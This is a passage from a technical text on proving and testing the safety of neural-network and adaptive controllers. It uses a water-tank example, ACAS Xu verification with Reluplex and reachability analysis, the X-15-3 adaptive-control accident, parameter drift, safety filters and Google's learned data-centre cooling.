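3. In both cases, a level at or below 10 m leads to another level at or below 10 m. The same argument applies to the next minute, and so on for as long as the tank runs.

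The proof uses the assumption that b is at least 1.2 only in step 2, and it doesn't need the upper limit of 2.0. If b were 1.1, a minute of full inflow at 10 m would take the water to 10.08 m. The proof also assumes that the level sensor is exact. If the sensor read 5 cm too low, the water could reach 10.05 m.

A less obvious assumption is that water flows in steadily during each minute. The tank equation gives the level only once a minute. If a whole minute's inflow arrived in the first ten seconds, a tank at 10 m with the weakest valve would briefly reach 10.83 m.

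The tank's rule, u = max(0, x − 9)/1.2, is also a very small neural network. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. The tank's rule needs one ReLU, and the first two steps of the proof cover the cases where it is off and where it is on. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ such cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

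### ACAS X, from table to neural network

Researchers have studied this problem most closely on ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that the FAA cites as existing experience with machine learning. Its designers describe an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, with penalties for collisions and for unnecessary alerts. They then solve it on the ground. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes the calculation, which starts with a score of zero for every advisory in every state and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation:

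Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the advisories a′ available in s′. The finished table holds a score for each advisory in each state. In flight, the system looks up its state and picks the advisory with the best score.

The table of advisory scores grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, it takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) trained neural networks to approximate the scores while preserving the ranking of the advisories, which cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. A later prototype used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.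 Each network has 300 ReLUs and scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn.

Compressing an ACAS-Xu lookup table into a neural network loses some information, so the network can give a different advisory from the table. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, mention a hybrid design called Safety Net that keeps the compressed data correct. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) instead uses a binary decision diagram, which stores the table as a sequence of yes-or-no questions and merges identical branches. The diagram reproduces the table exactly and is easier to verify. If a lossless method saves enough memory, a designer probably has little reason to prefer a network.

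### What Reluplex proved

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can prove statements about these networks for every input in a region by searching for a counterexample. To prove that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, the program looks for an input in that region that makes the network output "clear of conflict". If no such input exists, the statement is true.

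Apart from the ReLUs, the search is a linear programming problem, which the simplex method solves quickly. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output not to match, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, and a unit whose input can only be positive must be on. After Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the units, these ranges often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

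Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. They proved on 42 networks that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, and on one network that it is always a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it on 41 networks in about four and a half days in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

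After 11 hours, Reluplex also found a real error in one network. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network should either advise continuing that turn or output "clear of conflict". For one input it did neither, contradicting the table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

A different property failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues decided the behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, and the property didn't account for this. A verifier can't judge whether a property is the right one, so people have to do that.

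### Checking the aircraft as well as the network

All ten are open-loop properties, meaning they concern a single run of a network and leave out how the aircraft responds and what the network advises a second later. A network could always advise turning away from an intruder directly ahead and still cause a collision by advising the turn too late, or by then advising a turn back. Engineers have to analyse the closed loop of network and aircraft together to rule this out.

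One method is reachability analysis, which starts with a range of states, calculates a range that contains every state the plant could reach one step later, and repeats this from the new range. The result is often too pessimistic. In the tank, for example, the frozen rule opens the valve to at least 0.42 for levels from 9.5 to 10 m, and to 0.83 at 10 m. A crude analysis combines the 10 m level with the 0.42 opening, although the two never occur together, and so wrongly predicts that the water could reach 10.5 m.

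Smaller ranges reduce the error. With ranges of 5 cm, the same analysis gives 10.05 m. If the rule also opens the valve by an extra 0.05, as the teacher did to allow for an imperfect copy, the analysis gives 9.99 m and the proof succeeds. A safety margin therefore makes the controller easier to verify. But a plant with five state variables, each divided into 20 ranges, has 3.2 million combinations to check.

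Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude. They divided all such cases into 1.27 million small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the advisory needed to reach the set, and repeated the process from those positions. If this took them back to a distance of about 10 nautical miles, where the system first becomes active, they had found a path to a near-collision.

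The analysis favored the networks by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. The method still found collisions within a minute. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. The networks were an early prototype, so this is no evidence that ACAS Xu with its full table has the same fault. But the prototype had passed most of its open-loop checks, and they had not revealed the problem.

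Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for a narrower range of conditions. No encounter leads to a near-collision if the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The computer checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another collision. The proof covers a system that rounds its inputs before the network runs, so an operator relying on it would have to install the rounding too. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, just as the tank proof checks the level only once a minute.

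### Proofs without a time limit

Forward reachability usually gives guarantees for only a limited time, because each step starts from a range that is already too large. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) write in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that this time is typically seconds, not minutes or hours. They object that a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is.

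The tank proof has no time limit because the levels up to 10 m form an invariant set, which the plant never leaves once inside. Teuber and colleagues use the same idea for neural networks. They start from a control envelope already proved safe for unlimited time, which is a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. For the tank, the envelope is u ≥ (x − 9)/1.2. A verifier then searches the invariant set for a state in which the network's action falls outside the envelope. If there is none, the safety proof also applies to the network. An open-loop check is enough because the envelope already accounts for the physics.

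In practice the envelope is rarely linear. For example, a car's braking distance depends on the square of its speed. Most neural network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues approximate the curves with straight lines, then check each possible counterexample against the exact condition.

They applied this to networks of 270 ReLUs each that give climb and descent advisories, first assuming that the intruder flies level. The networks were safe for two of the eight previous advisories tested, "do not climb" and "do not descend". For the other six, the program listed every region in which the networks fail. In one example, the previous advisory was to climb, the network reversed it to a descent, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. When the intruder was itself climbing or descending, there were counterexamples to safety even for "do not climb" and "do not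 descend".

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. The network performed very well on average, which is what training usually optimises, but the analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its operating range because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

Many plants have no existing envelope that has been proved safe. For these, engineers can train a second neural network as a certificate, either a barrier function for the safe set or a Lyapunov function that decreases as the plant settles. Training makes the certificate satisfy its conditions at the sampled states, and a verifier has to check all the others. For a barrier certificate h, the verifier checks that every state with h ≥ 0 respects the limit, and that the controller always takes the plant from such a state to another one with h ≥ 0. In the tank, h = 10 − x meets both conditions.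 The verifier has to analyze the controller, the certificate and the plant's dynamics together, so verification can be hard even for a small plant.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

An annual competition measures what verifiers can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. A problem counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

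| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What each problem covers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function and controller for a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | Bands of states around the resting point | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Broad classes of encounter | 186 of 186 |
| Power-flow predictions for a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Loads close to a known profile | 68 of 69 |
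| Image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu problems are the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested. Three tools solved all of them within a time limit of about two minutes per problem, including the one property that Reluplex could not settle on any network in 2017.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what verifiers can prove about a controller. The image classifier is 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, but each of its verification problems covers only a tiny region around one picture. A controller needs a guarantee for every state it may meet, and the collision-avoidance networks that Teuber and colleagues proved safe in level flight have only a little over 10,000 parameters. A network of that size can be enough for a controller with a handful of sensors, but probably not for one that works from camera images.

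Six of the 12 safety certificates were invalid, so training a certificate without verifying it is risky. Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding errors are a known cause, and Katz and colleagues had already warned that their program's arithmetic didn't strictly guarantee its results. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check.

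### Demonstrating safety by counting failures

If a controller is too large to verify, engineers can run it and count failures. Suppose it fails with probability p in each trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent. For small p, that gives

p ≈ 3/n

Developers tested the ACAS Xu networks on about 1.5 million simulated encounters. A batch of that size without a collision supports a claim of at most one collision in 500,000 encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 such batches, drawing encounters at random from the whole operating range. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, the 100 batches contained seven near-collisions in total, so at least 93 contained none. An engineer who ran one batch would probably have concluded that the system was safe.

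Designers of airliner systems usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years. If one failure occurred, they would need about 4.7 billion hours. A simulator that ran a million times faster than real time would need only 3,000 hours. But its results would depend on whether it reproduced events that happen once in a billion hours, which nobody can check against experience.

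A partial proof can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose engineers can prove that the tank never overflows in dry weather, and storms make up one hour in a thousand. They then have to show only that the controller fails less than once in a million storm hours, which takes 3 million storm hours of testing. This is still 340 years, but it is a thousandth of the testing needed without the proof.

Operating hours logged with one version of a policy don't count towards a changed version unless engineers have an argument that links the two. For example, they can feed the recorded sensor readings into the new version and compare its commands with the recorded ones. If every command matches, the plant would have followed the same path, so the old hours count for the new version too. After the first command that differs, engineers can no longer tell from the log what the plant would have done.

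A proof is a stronger link between versions of a controller. If every version opens the tank's valve to at least (x − 9)/1.2, the tank can overflow only if an assumption fails, for example because the valve jams. Every hour the valve has worked is then evidence for all the versions, provided that a new version doesn't put more strain on it. Thousands of similar valves may be in service elsewhere, so their failure rate is much easier to establish than that of a new controller.

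### What can be proved about a controller that keeps learning

If learning will keep changing the policy, engineers can prove in advance that a range of policies is safe. The tank proof, for example, still holds if learning moves the valve's starting point to any level below 9 m. This kind of proof is usually harder for a neural network, which has thousands of weights and seldom has a single setting with such a clear effect.

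Engineers can instead verify the update rule. The learning program proposes new weights, and the controller installs them only if a verifier finishes checking them and finds no counterexample. If the verifier runs out of time, the controller keeps the old weights. Engineers have to establish in advance that the envelope is safe and that the verifier works. For Teuber and colleagues' networks, each successful proof took about 20 minutes on an ordinary laptop processor. That is fast enough for nightly updates, but not for a policy that changes every second.

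The third possibility is a safety filter, which can use the same condition as the verifier. Teuber and colleagues derive their condition with a tool designed to produce monitors for running systems, but they check the network against it before deployment. If the network passes, the plant doesn't need a filter for that condition. A network that changes slowly can use either method, but one that changes too often to check needs a filter that applies the condition at every step.

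Proofs about the learning algorithm itself, such as the one for DOPE, are much weaker because they limit only the expected cost.

### What AI-written proofs change

Formal proofs about software used to take so much work that few projects attempted them. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Language models can now write some machine-checkable proofs about software, such as a proof that a program makes no memory errors on any input up to a certain size.

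This should make it much easier to prove that a filter's code does what its designers intended. The tank's filter needs only a few lines of code, far fewer than an operating system kernel. AI also helps write the verifiers. Two researchers used Claude Code, a programming agent, to build one called vibecheck in two months. Ladner and colleagues report that it came second in the 2026 competition, with no wrong answers on the main set of problems.

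The AI's proof can be long and unreadable, because a small, trusted program checks every step. Engineers still have to read the statement being proved, because a valid proof that the water in a tank stays below 10 m does not rule out an overflow if the rim is at 9.8 m.

Reducing the computation a proof needs doesn't make the model of the plant any more accurate. A proof checker can confirm that the tank never overflows if b is at least 1.2, but it can't determine the value of b. In the competition's quadrotor problems, for example, the dynamics are a small neural network trained to imitate the quadrotor's equations of motion. A proof about that network applies to a real quadrotor only if someone has also bounded the difference between the network's behavior and the real quadrotor's.

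A formal proof does at least require every assumption to be stated, which gives engineers a list of things to measure. For the tank, the first is the valve gain. If the measured gain is below 1.2, the theorem does not apply to that tank.

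## What happens when the plant changes

Suppose the tank's valve has clogged since the engineers proved their rule safe, and its gain has fallen to 0.8. With the water at 9.6 m, the rule u = (x − 9)/1.2 still opens the valve to 0.5. Under full inflow, the level a minute later is

9.6 + 1 − 0.8 · 0.5 = 10.2 m

The proof is correct, but it covers only gains of at least 1.2. At 10.2 m the rule opens the valve fully, but this removes only 0.8 m of water a minute, so the level keeps rising by 0.2 m a minute until the storm ends. A safety filter that assumes a gain of at least 1.2 also fails, because at 9.6 m it accepts any opening of 0.5 or more.

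A controller that had learned about the clog could still protect the tank from a short storm by keeping the water lower beforehand. If the valve is shut when a ten-minute storm begins and fully open from the second minute, the water rises 1 m in the first minute and 0.2 m in each of the next nine, or 2.8 m in total. The tank has enough room for this if the water is at or below 7.2 m when the storm begins. The frozen rule lets the water stand at 9 m, and a storm that begins at that level makes the tank overflow in the second minute.

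A changing plant is the strongest reason to let a controller adapt. Engineers have been building adaptive controllers for about seven decades, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), and some of them have failed in ways that a controller with fixed parameters cannot.

### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was an American rocket aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968 at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight and a strong effect lower down. The control gain set how far the tail moved for a given error in the aircraft's rate of rotation. Two of the three aircraft used fixed gains, while the third, the X-15-3, had a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gain.

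The designers wanted the gain to be as high as possible without making the aircraft unstable. The MH-96 measured oscillation at the frequencies where instability would first appear. It lowered the gain when the oscillation grew too large and raised it otherwise.

This worked well on most flights. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights and reports better damping during re-entry than with fixed gains. The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance, and the handling stayed the same even after engineers coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental material. But in denser air, pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft about equally.

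On 15 November 1967, a minute after the X-15-3's launch, the motor of an onboard experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft slowly yawed off its heading. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the times of what followed. At 10:34:01 the pilot, Michael Adams, reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began swinging the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

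The MH-96 set its gain from one signal, which things other than the aircraft's stability could alter. The 1971 report describes two resulting failures. Large commands saturated the electronics, which hid the small oscillations that the MH-96 was supposed to detect. The gain then rose past the point of instability, and the oscillation grew until the tail was moving as fast as it could. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so saturation in one left no control over the other. Electrical noise could cause the opposite error, because the MH-96 treated it as oscillation and lowered gain that the aircraft needed.

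Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the oscillations induced by the MH-96 destroyed the aircraft. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillations by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues reported in 2014, in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, that this was the only accident so far to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. We can't infer much about how often adaptive controllers fail from one accident with so many causes. But it does show that an adaptive controller can raise its own gain until the aircraft becomes unstable, a danger that a fixed gain avoids.

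In their 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstructed the flight in simulation, representing the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and developed the control oscillation, whereas with a modern adaptive controller it recovered and completed the manoeuvre. Their 2010 paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, develops the design further by combining adaptation with gains scheduled in advance for different flight conditions.

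The 2008 paper's claim that a modern controller would have made every X-15 flight safe goes well beyond this evidence. The simulated fault was a permanent loss of effectiveness in one control surface, but the real disturbance was electrical noise that lasted nearly three minutes and also affected the pilot's instruments. The simulation did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin either.

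### How an adaptive controller can drift into instability

Engineers use "drift" for two problems. The first, which Bista (2026) calls "deployment drift" in *Reinforcement Learning*, is a change in the plant or its surroundings, such as the clogging valve. The second is parameter drift, in which an adaptive controller's settings keep moving even though the plant has not changed.

Suppose a controller holds the water near 8 m, using a clean valve with a gain of 2.0:

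u = 0.2 + k(x − 8)

The 0.2 balances an expected inflow of 0.4 m a minute, and k, which starts at 0.25, sets the strength of the correction. An error is a sign that the correction is too weak, so every minute the controller raises k by 0.01 times the square of the error.

Now suppose the inflow is really 0.5. The water settles 20 cm too high, because the valve opens the extra amount only when there is an error. The error never disappears, so k keeps rising. By the time k reaches 0.5, the error has shrunk to 10 cm, and the operators have seen only improvement.

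If the valve responds at once, the loop is stable as long as k is below 1. But if the valve takes a minute to respond and the engineers left this delay out of their model, every correction arrives a minute late. Once k passes 0.5, the water level then rises and falls by more each time. Behaviour that the model leaves out, usually because it is fast, is called unmodelled dynamics. In this tank, k takes about a day to reach 0.5. With half as much unexpected inflow it would take four days, so a smaller disturbance only delays the instability.

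Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the standard adaptive algorithms of the time had this problem. Those algorithms came with stability proofs, but the proofs required engineers to know the plant's relative degree, which measures how directly its output follows its input at high frequencies. Fast dynamics missing from the model make this number wrong. The example plant was

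y = 2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229) · u

where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The controller's design took account of only the first factor. The second hardly affects slow signals but delays fast ones.

With a constant target of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, the output appeared to settle, but one of the controller's parameters drifted until the system became unstable. A constant disturbance also eventually made the system unstable. As in the tank, the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remained in the output.

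Rohrs and colleagues also found that the system became unstable faster when the target itself oscillated at 16.1 radians a second. At that frequency, the controlled plant's response lagged by half a cycle, so each correction reinforced the error it was meant to reduce. Engineers can avoid such targets, but they can't rule out disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues concluded in their 1983 report that existing adaptive algorithms could not be "used with confidence in practical designs". *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) includes this counterexample among several failures that theorists can explain and designers can avoid.

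### Why a well-run plant gives an estimator little to learn from

Some adaptive controllers estimate the plant's properties and then use the estimates to adjust their settings. The estimates are better when the inputs vary more, but good operation usually keeps the inputs steady.

Suppose the tank also has a small leak of unknown size, and the operators have kept the valve half open all week. The water leaves at 0.6 m a minute. A gain of 1.2 with no leak explains this, but so does a gain of 0.8 with a leak of 0.2. Another month of the same data would not show which is right. Sensor noise can move the estimates from one explanation to the other without making the predictions any worse. If the operators opened the valve fully for a minute, the outflow would be 1.2 m in the first case and 1.0 m in the second.

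Control engineers call an input "persistently exciting" if it varies enough to separate such explanations. Without such input, an adaptive controller can suffer from bursting, in which its estimates drift during calm operation until the controller becomes unstable. The resulting oscillation supplies the varied data that corrects the estimates, but they start to drift again once the plant settles. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) derives a lower bound on how badly a wide class of estimation algorithms can perform when excitation is insufficient and disturbances are present.

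Anderson adds that a model identified under one controller is valid only for a restricted range of other controllers. In the tank, both explanations predict the outflow correctly while the valve stays half open. Their predictions differ only when a new controller opens the valve further, which is when accuracy matters most.

Engineers can add small test movements to supply the missing variation. These movements waste energy or disturb production, and on some plants the informative tests bring the plant close to the limit that the operators are trying to avoid.

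### Repairs and what they assume

The simplest fix for parameter drift is a dead zone, which stops adaptation while the error is small enough to be caused by ordinary disturbances. If the tank's controller doesn't adapt to errors of up to 20 cm, k stays at 0.25. But engineers have to know how large disturbances can get. If the unexpected inflow is 0.2 m a minute instead of 0.1, k rises to 0.5, the edge of instability, before the error falls to 20 cm.

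Another repair, called σ-modification, continually pulls the parameter back towards a nominal value, often zero. If the tank's controller also subtracts 0.0004k every minute, k settles at about 0.40. This protects the tank only while the unexpected inflow stays below about 0.14 m a minute. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) points out that the size of the remaining error depends on the plant's unknown parameter, so engineers cannot calculate it beforehand. The pull also makes the parameter an unreliable estimate of the plant.

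Projection keeps the parameter inside a fixed range. A cap of 0.45 on k would prevent the instability whatever the inflow, but the engineers would need to know that the limit was 0.5 to choose that cap. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) found in experiments that projection stopped the drift, but reported no well-defined procedure for choosing the cap. One suggestion is to run the controller several times without a cap and see how far its parameters move, which is risky on a large plant.

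In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics. Their result covers linear plants whose properties are unknown but constant and whose full state the controller can measure, so it doesn't cover a plant with a valve that is still clogging.

Designers can also choose when the controller adapts. The modern X-15 controller calculates how much of the error comes from saturated actuators and adapts only to the rest, which requires knowing the actuators' limits. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) proposes using performance to decide when to stop adapting.

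NASA applied several of these lessons in the controller for its heavy rocket, the Space Launch System. A fixed-gain controller provides most of the control, and a simple adaptive part raises the gain when the tracking error is excessive and lowers it when unwanted frequencies appear. In 2013 NASA tested the controller on an F/A-18 aircraft, which flew more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's (NASA, 2015). The tests support using an adaptive part with a narrow, well-understood function, but they are much weaker evidence for using a neural network that can change all its weights.

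### Monitoring, retraining and approving again

An operator who keeps the controller frozen has to notice when the plant leaves the range that the engineers assumed. For the tank, a monitor can calculate the valve gain from the water balance:

b = (x + q − x′)/u

Suppose the measurement errors add up to at most 5 cm. With the valve half open, a gain of 1.2 removes 60 cm in a minute and a gain of 0.8 removes 40 cm, so one minute is enough to tell them apart. With the valve one-tenth open, the difference is only 4 cm, which the measurement errors could hide. In a dry month the valve stays shut, and the monitor gets no data about the gain.

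A scheduled test is a better way to detect a clogging valve than watching for a drop in performance, because the tank can go months without an overflow if no storm comes. If the operators open the valve fully for one minute each day, when the water is low enough to do so safely, they know the gain to within 0.05.

When the monitor raises an alarm, engineers can retrain the controller and put it through the release cycle again, which is how the FAA expects designers to update learned AI. But if cleaning the valve restores the original assumption, the old proof applies again and they can keep the existing controller. Retraining makes more sense when the change is permanent, such as when a new factory upstream alters the inflow.

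### Fine-tuning online from an offline policy

A controller can also start with a policy trained offline and keep learning on the plant, like the photobioreactor controller, which engineers fine-tuned daily. This avoids the worst problems of learning from scratch, but performance often drops when online updates begin.

One cause of the early drop is the pessimism that protected the policy offline. Suppose that at 9.6 m the usual opening of 0.6 leads to a total future reward of −10, but conservative Q-learning has estimated it at −40. On the plant, the controller tries an opening of 0.9, which wastes energy and leads to −25. This is worse than −10 but looks better than −40, so the learner switches to the wasteful opening. It will return to 0.6 only after it has tried that opening again and corrected the estimate. If it had tried an opening that was too small, it could have caused an overflow.

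Calibrated Q-learning addresses this by preventing the estimates from falling below the returns the old controller achieved. In the example, the value of 0.6 could not fall below about −10, so −25 would not look like an improvement. Engineers can also keep the offline log in the training data, for example by drawing half of each batch from it, so that the network retains what it learned there. Or they can run the offline policy unchanged until they have enough new data to begin updating it.

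These remedies work best if the plant hasn't changed since the log was recorded. Suppose the valve's gain was 1.6 when the operators recorded the log. With the water at 9.6 m in a storm, an opening of 0.4 raised the level to 9.96 m. If wear has since reduced the gain to 1.1, the same opening raises it to 10.16 m, but half of every batch still contains the old result. The plant may also be unable to achieve the returns used for calibration with the worn valve. The engineers should discard or correct the records that depend on the valve, but they can keep the records of inflow and electricity prices.

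A fallback controller can limit the damage from an early drop in performance during fine-tuning. In AutoSafe, a certified fallback controller kept a physical cart-pole safe during learning. That controller's certificate also depends on a model, though, so a heavier pole or a worn motor could invalidate it. Fine-tuning without such protection is suitable only where the plant can tolerate some violations.

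### Adapting only the filter's model

If the valve's gain is the only thing that has changed, engineers can leave the policy alone and update the gain in the safety filter. Let L be a lower limit on the current gain. The filter then requires

u ≥ (x − 9)/L

The tank proof holds for any L of at least 1.0, provided the real gain is no lower than L. Engineers can therefore approve this whole family of filters before switch-on, but they still have to verify the procedure that sets L.

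Suppose the last test measured a gain of 1.30, with an error of at most 0.05, and the engineers know that clogging lowers the gain by at most 0.01 a day. After n days without another test,

L = 1.25 − 0.01n

After ten days L is 1.15, and the filter opens the valve earlier. After 25 days L falls to 1.0, and the operators have to test the valve or restrict the inflow. Missing data make this filter more cautious, whereas an ordinary estimator would keep its last value or start to drift.

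Setting L too low wastes some storage and energy, but setting it too high can flood the tank. A sensible rule would therefore let the program lower L automatically but require an engineer's approval to raise it.

Tightening a filter can come too late on a plant with momentum. The train that needed 200 m to stop from 20 m/s needs 250 m if worn brakes can slow it at only 0.8 m/s². Suppose the filter is updated for the wear when the train is 220 m from the buffer and still moving at 20 m/s. The old filter allowed this state, but no action can now stop the train in time. The filter has to account in advance for the wear that could occur before the next measurement.

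For a complicated plant, engineers may have to learn the filter's model from data, as in CAPSULE. CAPSULE still had some violations, and updating such a model on the plant would add the problems of excitation and drift. The approach is most convincing when the filter depends on a few physical quantities that operators can measure directly.

### How fast the plant changes and how long approval takes

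Retraining and approving again works if the plant stays within its proven range until the new controller arrives. Suppose the gain falls by v a day, operators test it daily with an error of at most 0.05, and a new release takes T days. To finish before the gain reaches 1.2, they must start when the measured gain is no lower than

1.2 + 0.05 + v(T + 1)

where the extra day allows for the time between tests. If the gain falls by 0.001 a day and approval takes 180 days, they have to start at about 1.43. A clean valve has a gain of 2.0, so they have plenty of warning. If the gain falls by 0.01 a day, the formula gives 3.06, which is higher than the gain of a new valve. They would need an approval process that took less than 75 days, even if they started as soon as they had installed the valve. If they could not shorten the process that much, they would have to clean the valve more often or use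 a filter that adjusts to the gain.

No release cycle could have been fast enough for the X-15, because the air around it changed from almost nothing to a strong flow within a minute or two of re-entry. But the designers knew this would happen on every flight. When engineers can foresee and measure a change, they can store a suitable gain for each condition and approve the whole schedule in advance. The controller then responds in a fraction of a second without any learning after release.

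Learning on the plant has the clearest advantage when the plant changes too quickly to wait for a new release and too unpredictably for a schedule, but slowly enough for the controller to collect useful data. Even then, enforcing a hard limit requires a filter whose assumptions still hold after the plant changes. If a branch jams the tank's valve during a storm, the water can reach the rim within minutes, so the tank needs a second drain or a way to shut off the inflow.

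## What working plants have done

Learned controllers have run cooling systems in data centres, a distillation column in a chemical plant and experimental fusion machines, and they have advised operators at coal-fired power stations. Most learned from logs or in a simulator rather than from live trials. The main exceptions are some cooling controllers, which kept learning in service with an older controller available as a backup.

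### Google's move from advice to direct control

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that used neural networks to recommend settings for data-centre cooling. Operators checked the recommendations and applied them by hand. They learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found the work too time-consuming. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 the system was applying the settings itself in several data centres.

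Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and its networks predict how combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It discards combinations whose effects it can't predict with confidence, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use among the remaining combinations that meet the operators' safety limits. The data centre's local control system checks the command against its own limits before carrying it out. If the system violates a limit anyway, control switches automatically to a neutral state, and the operators can return to the old rules at any time.

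The local check acts as a safety filter, though Gamble and Gao describe no proof that a command that passes it will keep the servers cool. Google also confined the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

By Google's own figures, the energy saving rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the extra data. But they compare the system with performance before the AI took over, so any other improvement Google made in those months would also count as a saving.

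Researchers disagree about whether the control system in Google's data centres used reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it that way, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without confirmation from a public primary source. The best evidence that it was reinforcement learning is a later paper in which DeepMind and Google staff write that their reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one used in the data centres. The label matters little for safety, because learned networks chose the actions and kept changing as new data came in.

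### Three hours of random settings on a live server floor

A different Google team wanted a controller that could quickly learn to cool a new server floor. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) let a program experiment in a large working data centre with dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a water valve.

The program began with a model in which its actions had no effect. For three hours it changed every fan and valve setting at random, in small steps 30 seconds apart. Engineers kept each setting within a range taken from past operation and capped the size of each step. The program then fitted a linear model to the results and used it for model predictive control.

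The system kept updating its model during operation, but only when a prediction missed by more than two standard deviations. Most hours on a server floor are uneventful, so learning from all of them would have swamped the model with steady-state data. Updating only after large errors is a simple way to address the shortage of informative data in a well-run plant.

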